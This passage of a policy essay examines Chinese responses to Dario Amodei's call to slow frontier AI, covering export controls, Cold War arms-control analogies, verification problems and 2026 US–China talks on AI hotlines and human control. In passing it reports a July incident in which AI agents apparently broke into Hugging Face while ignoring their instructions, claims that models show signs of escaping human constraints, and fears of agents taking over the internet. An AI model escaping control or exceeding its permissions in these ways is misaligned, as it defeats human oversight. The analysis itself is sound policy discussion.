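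The article appeared a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI was outpacing its safeguards. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign that the timing was coordinated, and observed that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and rivalry. These are a security minister's responsibilities, so the list may reflect the views of Chen's ministry more than those of the whole government. The day after the article came out, the internet regulator issued a new version of its AI governance framework, which is guidance, not law. Martin reports that the framework names loss of control as a core risk.

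The Qiushi essay is much closer to what the scholars say. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that AI command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict. Qing adds that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival.

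Xue and Yan had already published similar warnings, so scholars were not waiting for the party's permission to raise the subject. But the essay in Qiushi makes it safer for other Chinese academics to write about human extinction, because they can now cite the party's own journal. The essay is much weaker as evidence of the danger itself, since Qing gives no example of a model escaping constraints, though Zhong's commentary on the journal's website had described the Hugging Face case in July.

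Both Qiushi authors also use the danger to criticise the United States. Zhong blames the July incident on an American preference for market-driven development with little attention to safety. Qing does not name Washington but accuses "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and says this has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Their warnings may be sincere, but they also support China's case against containment.

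Qing sees a threat to human survival but proposes mild remedies: firm safety limits, systems for early warning and emergency response, and long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons. Since the major powers are unlikely to agree on much soon, Qing suggests they start with less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

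## Would they trust limits proposed by a country that is ahead?

Chinese scholars who fear losing control of AI do not suggest that China slow down on its own. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that American companies slow down and that Washington then seek joint limits with Beijing. He also wanted America to stay as far ahead of China as it could in the meantime, and most of the Chinese response has been about that.

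### The American case for a large lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI has increasingly helped to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other reason is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents, just as prone to ignore its instructions, could take over the entire internet. He doesn't want companies to stop training models, only to take enough time to make them safe. His plan has three steps:

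- **Evaluators inside the companies.** Outside experts would get nearly the same access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. American competitors would need an antitrust waiver to discuss this, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).
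- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Just below the pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares it to SALT, the talks in which Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear missiles.

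Qian quotes Amodei's view that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". If American models were seven months ahead and Chinese companies kept improving at the same rate, American companies could spend five extra months on safety and still be two months ahead. If they needed a year, they would end up five months behind, and Amodei considers a Chinese lead a grave danger.

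Amodei wants Washington to lengthen the lead by withholding advanced chips from China, stopping smuggling and preventing the unauthorised distillation of American models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He expects these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

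NDTV noted that the phrase "as large as possible" echoes the Biden administration, and Sullivan used almost the same words in 2022. Amodei wants the lead partly to make room for caution, which was not Sullivan's argument in that speech. But the effect on a Chinese company that can't buy chips is the same under either policy. Anthropic also wrote, in a policy paper about the competition in 2028, that leading democracies can shape the rules and norms for AI, a reason that has little to do with caution.

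Americans disagree about how much time their lead would give them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs couldn't learn from American labs. On this view, Chinese labs would also slow down if American labs did, so America could slow down without an agreement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risks very small would take many years. No plausible American lead is that long, so Lifland expects Washington would need a deal with China.

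Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. This is a serious gap in the argument, because slowing down uses up some of the lead, and a government that always wants the largest possible lead will never find a good moment to start. Beijing also cannot know whether Washington would use the extra months for safety or for getting further ahead.

### How a rule can preserve a gap

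Shen Yi of Fudan set out the Chinese objection in an October 2026 essay for the Global Times. Washington's 2025 AI action plan emphasises American leadership. Shen argues that when this goal becomes absolute, America can feel secure only while nobody can challenge its advantages. Officials who think this way will treat any narrowing of the gap as a threat, even if China does nothing hostile with its technology, and any rules they propose then will probably be designed to stop the narrowing. Shen therefore warns that talk of "arms control" could "entrench existing technological disparities in international rules".

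Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, had made a similar point on 14 September, telling the Global Times that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages or holding back other countries. Xin also complained that Washington was so busy containing China that it was neglecting safety. The day before, asked about slowing down, President Trump had said that America was ahead of China and should stay there. Xin therefore accuses Washington of regulating too little in order to stay ahead, but also fears that it will use regulation for the same purpose. Both could be true, because a government can leave its own companies alone while asking other countries to accept limits.

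Whether a rule preserves a gap depends on the rule. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some measure of ability and the best Chinese model scores 90.

- **A speed limit** of 10 points a year would bring the scores to 150 and 140 after five years. China would still be 10 points behind, although the same rule applied to both countries.
- **A pause** would leave the scores at 100 and 90 for as long as it lasted.
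- **A ceiling** of 120 would let China catch up, because American companies would reach it first and have to wait.
- **Chip controls** would slow only China, so the gap would grow.

Shen and Xin's objection is therefore strong against pauses and general speed limits, but weak against ceilings. Amodei's speed limit is hard to classify because it would apply only to recursive self-improvement. The companies closest to that are probably American, so the limit might slow America more than China at first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) says he wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Beijing would have to accept a speed limit while Washington kept withholding the chips that China needs to catch up.

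If a lead were enough to discredit a rule, this objection would also apply to almost any rule, because some country is nearly always ahead. Neither Shen nor Xin says how small the lead would have to be for a rule to be credible. Shen still thinks that each country could accept constraints that also bind the other.

Some Americans think the Chinese objection is realistic. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade if China refuses a mutual deal. That might work, but to Shen, a deal made under such a threat would look much like a unilateral constraint.

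### Who answered Amodei?

Chinese officials and state media replied within two days. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper good governance of AI.

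Few international relations scholars seem to have answered Amodei by name. Xin's quoted remarks don't mention him, although the article around them does. According to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua replied to Amodei and linked his position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-source models. CoinGape covers cryptocurrency and is a weak source for a Chinese scholar's views, but the report is plausible because the Global Times also cited an expert who blamed commercial interests.

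The same Global Times article quotes Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, who found Amodei's essay contradictory. Amodei admits that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, but also wants to restrict China. Xiang has a point, though governments often negotiate with rivals they are restricting. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles while the West refused to sell Moscow advanced computers.

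Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), in the same newspaper, cited Chinese experts who argued that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse share the aim of containing China. NDTV also found that Trump and Amodei agree on keeping China from catching up. But their disagreement still matters to anyone worried about losing control of AI, since Amodei would slow American companies and Trump would not.

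The most detailed Chinese reply to Anthropic came before Amodei's essay. On 4 June 2026, the company's report *When AI Builds Itself* warned that AI might be able to design and train its own successors within two years, and proposed that leading labs in several countries slow down or pause together if they could check on one another. Yao Xu and four colleagues at Fudan replied on 17 June in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

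Yao's team thought the proposal would fail mainly because nobody could verify it. Inspectors can see a missile silo, but a company can train a model secretly in a private data centre. American AI is also moving onto classified military networks, where outsiders can see even less. Companies update their models every few weeks or months, so the technology might pass through several generations before governments finished negotiating. A pause among the largest labs would also leave out thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers.

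The best of these objections is that limits would be hard to verify, and it doesn't depend on distrust of America. The New Indian Express raises it against Amodei's comparison with SALT. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training its successor looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could help, since they would see what satellites can't. But METR, Amodei's example of such a group, is American, so Beijing would have to trust an American group's findings about Anthropic, and Washington would want equally good access to Chinese labs.

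Yao's team also questioned Anthropic's motives. The company had filed confidentially to go public three days before its report, soon after investors valued it at $965 billion. A reputation for safety could raise that value, and a pause could protect a leading company from new competitors. Anthropic released a new model on 9 June. Amodei had not signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Yao's team found the change in position suspicious.

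Amodei answers the last point in his September essay, where he writes that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to show researchers much about the dangers of later ones. The timing of the share sale is awkward for Anthropic, but a company can profit from a true warning. Yao's team made a better criticism when they pointed out that Anthropic's restrictions on mass surveillance mainly protect Americans. They cited a *Financial Times* report that the company had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence agency, use its model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official could reasonably hesitate to accept safety rules from a company that was doing this work.

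### What the Cold War comparison supports

A limit can be worth accepting even if it leaves a country behind. An AI system that escaped human control could do great harm in China, whichever country built it. A Chinese government that seriously feared this might prefer to be six months behind in a slow and careful competition than three months behind in a reckless one.

The New Indian Express describes a formal model of this choice by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that Amodei's essay emphasised the wrong thing. By the newspaper's count, the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on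 sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

Shen's example is Cold War arms control, which Shen says worked because Washington and Moscow, though hostile, recognised a common interest in preventing human annihilation. Shen thinks that nuclear treaties can't simply be copied for AI, but that two principles of arms control still apply: each country recognises the other's legitimate security interests, and both accept constraints.

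The history supports Shen only in part. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. That year the two countries set up a hotline and signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. So unequal powers can agree on limits. But the treaty left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect from a distance, and it didn't stop Moscow from building more missiles.

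The Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, after it had roughly caught up with the United States and limits on its missiles would no longer keep it in second place. Amodei wants a similar agreement while the American lead is as large as possible, which has little precedent in the Cold War. That history gives more reason to hope for narrow agreements that leave the weaker country free to catch up.

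In 1963 China was itself behind, having not yet tested a nuclear weapon. Its government denounced the test ban as an attempt by the nuclear powers to keep their monopoly, refused to sign, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. Shen doesn't mention this, but China was making the same argument then, that the rules suit those who already have the technology.

### Limits they would accept

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua (2026) suggests building on the 2024 US–China agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, which came six months after the two governments' first official talks on AI in Geneva. Sun proposes persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, taking it to the United Nations, and extending it to other weapons or systems with a strong deterrent effect. Scholars and retired officers could first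 work out in Track II talks which systems to include.

Sun considers it unrealistic to ban AI completely from the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces, and thinks AI may have benefits there. Sun would instead have experts divide the process into separate steps and look for the dangers of AI in each. An AI program that checks whether a communications cable works, for example, is probably less dangerous than one that estimates for a president how likely it is that missiles are coming.

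The 2024 principle does not require either country to give up a capability it says it wants, which is probably why they could agree on it. This also makes it weak, because outsiders cannot see whether a president makes a decision independently or simply approves what a computer recommends.

Sun insists that cooperation should not create a "G2", a world run by China and America together. In Pekingnology's *Beijing's new language for managing competition with the U.S* (2026), an interviewer from Guancha.cn remarks to the researcher Jia Min that Trump had repeatedly used the term. Sun says the two countries simply have responsibilities that come with their abilities, but also writes that no effective system can work without both. A government in Brazil or India might not see much difference between this and a G2. It could object that the two countries were writing rules to protect their joint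 lead, just as Shen objects that America writes rules to protect its own.

Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and prefers small steps. Chinese and American experts could compare how they test models for safety, explain what each country means by its technical terms, and explore ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. Xiao hopes this cooperation will gradually build enough trust to manage shared risks.

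Cai Cuihong of Fudan told Guancha.cn in August that expectations should not be too high. Cai looks for problems that cross borders, that no country can solve alone, and that the two can work on without revealing their most sensitive technology. Cai lists four areas:

- **Strategic security.** The two countries would try to stop AI from causing military miscalculation, and would reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons. Cai considers this the most urgent area.
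- **Managing risks.** They would look for common ways to test whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or departs from what its users want. They could also warn each other of serious accidents and agree not to use AI to attack hospitals or power grids.
- **Public goods.** They could work together on public health, climate and disaster warnings, where the benefits are easiest to explain to the public.
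- **Global governance.** They could help developing countries take part in making rules and get access to data and computing power.

Cai does not expect much cooperation soon on core models, training data, advanced chips or military uses of AI. This doubt about military cooperation seems to contradict Cai's emphasis on military miscalculation. Cai probably means that the two armed forces won't share technology or reveal their systems, but can still agree on what those systems must not do.

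Shen similarly proposes incident reporting, tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions, emergency communication, and human control over critical systems. Hardly any of these proposals would limit how capable a model may become, so they avoid the objection that limits would lock in the leading country's advantage. For the same reason, they would do little to slow the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei.

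### Do they ask for chips in return?

Chinese scholars complain about export controls, but none of those cited below explicitly makes easing them a condition for cooperation. Two of them, Li Yan of CICIR and Chen Qi of Tsinghua, gave their views in a June article by People's Daily Online (2026).

| Author | What the author asks for | Does cooperation depend on easier export controls? |
|---|---|---|
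| Sun | Cooperation first in less sensitive areas | No |
| Xiao | A change in how Washington thinks about China | No |
| Cai | Cooperation that leaves sensitive technology alone | No; expects chips to stay off the agenda |
| Chen | Joint work in "non-sensitive areas" | No |
| Li | Cooperation on the basis of mutual trust | Not explicitly, but accuses Washington of containment |
| Shen | Acceptance that China will develop advanced technology | Not explicitly, but warns that restrictions leave less room for cooperation |

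Li and Xiao disagree most clearly about trust. Li would base cooperation on it, whereas Xiao wants the two countries to cooperate even without it and build trust as they go. If Beijing followed Li's advice strictly, every new American restriction could become a reason to postpone the talks. Under Xiao's approach, the talks would be most useful when relations were bad. Li was speaking to the party's main newspaper, though, and "mutual trust" is a standard diplomatic phrase, so he may not have meant it as a firm requirement.

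Perhaps these scholars don't ask for chips because their proposals would require little of China. A hotline is useful to both countries, so neither needs a concession in return. If Washington asked China to slow its best labs, Chinese authors would have a much stronger reason to demand something in return, and chips would be an obvious choice. Of the people who have written about a slowdown, Americans talk most openly about leverage. Amodei would keep the chip controls during any cooperation, and Salib would be ready to threaten new pressure.

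### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Xiao and colleagues report that Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and agreed to launch official talks on AI. The two leaders also adopted a Chinese phrase for the whole relationship, "constructive strategic stability". The phrase means generally steady relations, not the nuclear condition that military experts call strategic stability. Jia Min points out that China's explanation of the phrase accepts competition "within proper limits", although Beijing used to avoid the word "competition". That makes it easier for Chinese scholars to discuss rules for competition, but the May agreement on talks set no such rules for AI.

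Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side at talks in September. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both delegations to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay.

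The hotline is close to what Xiao, Cai and Shen wanted. But in October Shen still listed incident reporting and emergency channels among the things the two countries could begin to set up. Either the hotline wasn't yet working or Shen thought it wasn't enough.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

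If Bessent's account is right, the leaders went further than Sun's proposal in one respect, because Sun wanted to add only certain strategic systems and Bessent spoke of military decisions in general. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a list of targets every ten seconds is involved but may have little control. The two governments have also not announced a limit on how capable their companies' models may become or how fast they may improve.

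Washington got these talks without easing its export controls. It tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and Xi still discussed AI with him. Beijing did not insist on getting more chips first, at least for talks about hotlines and human control.
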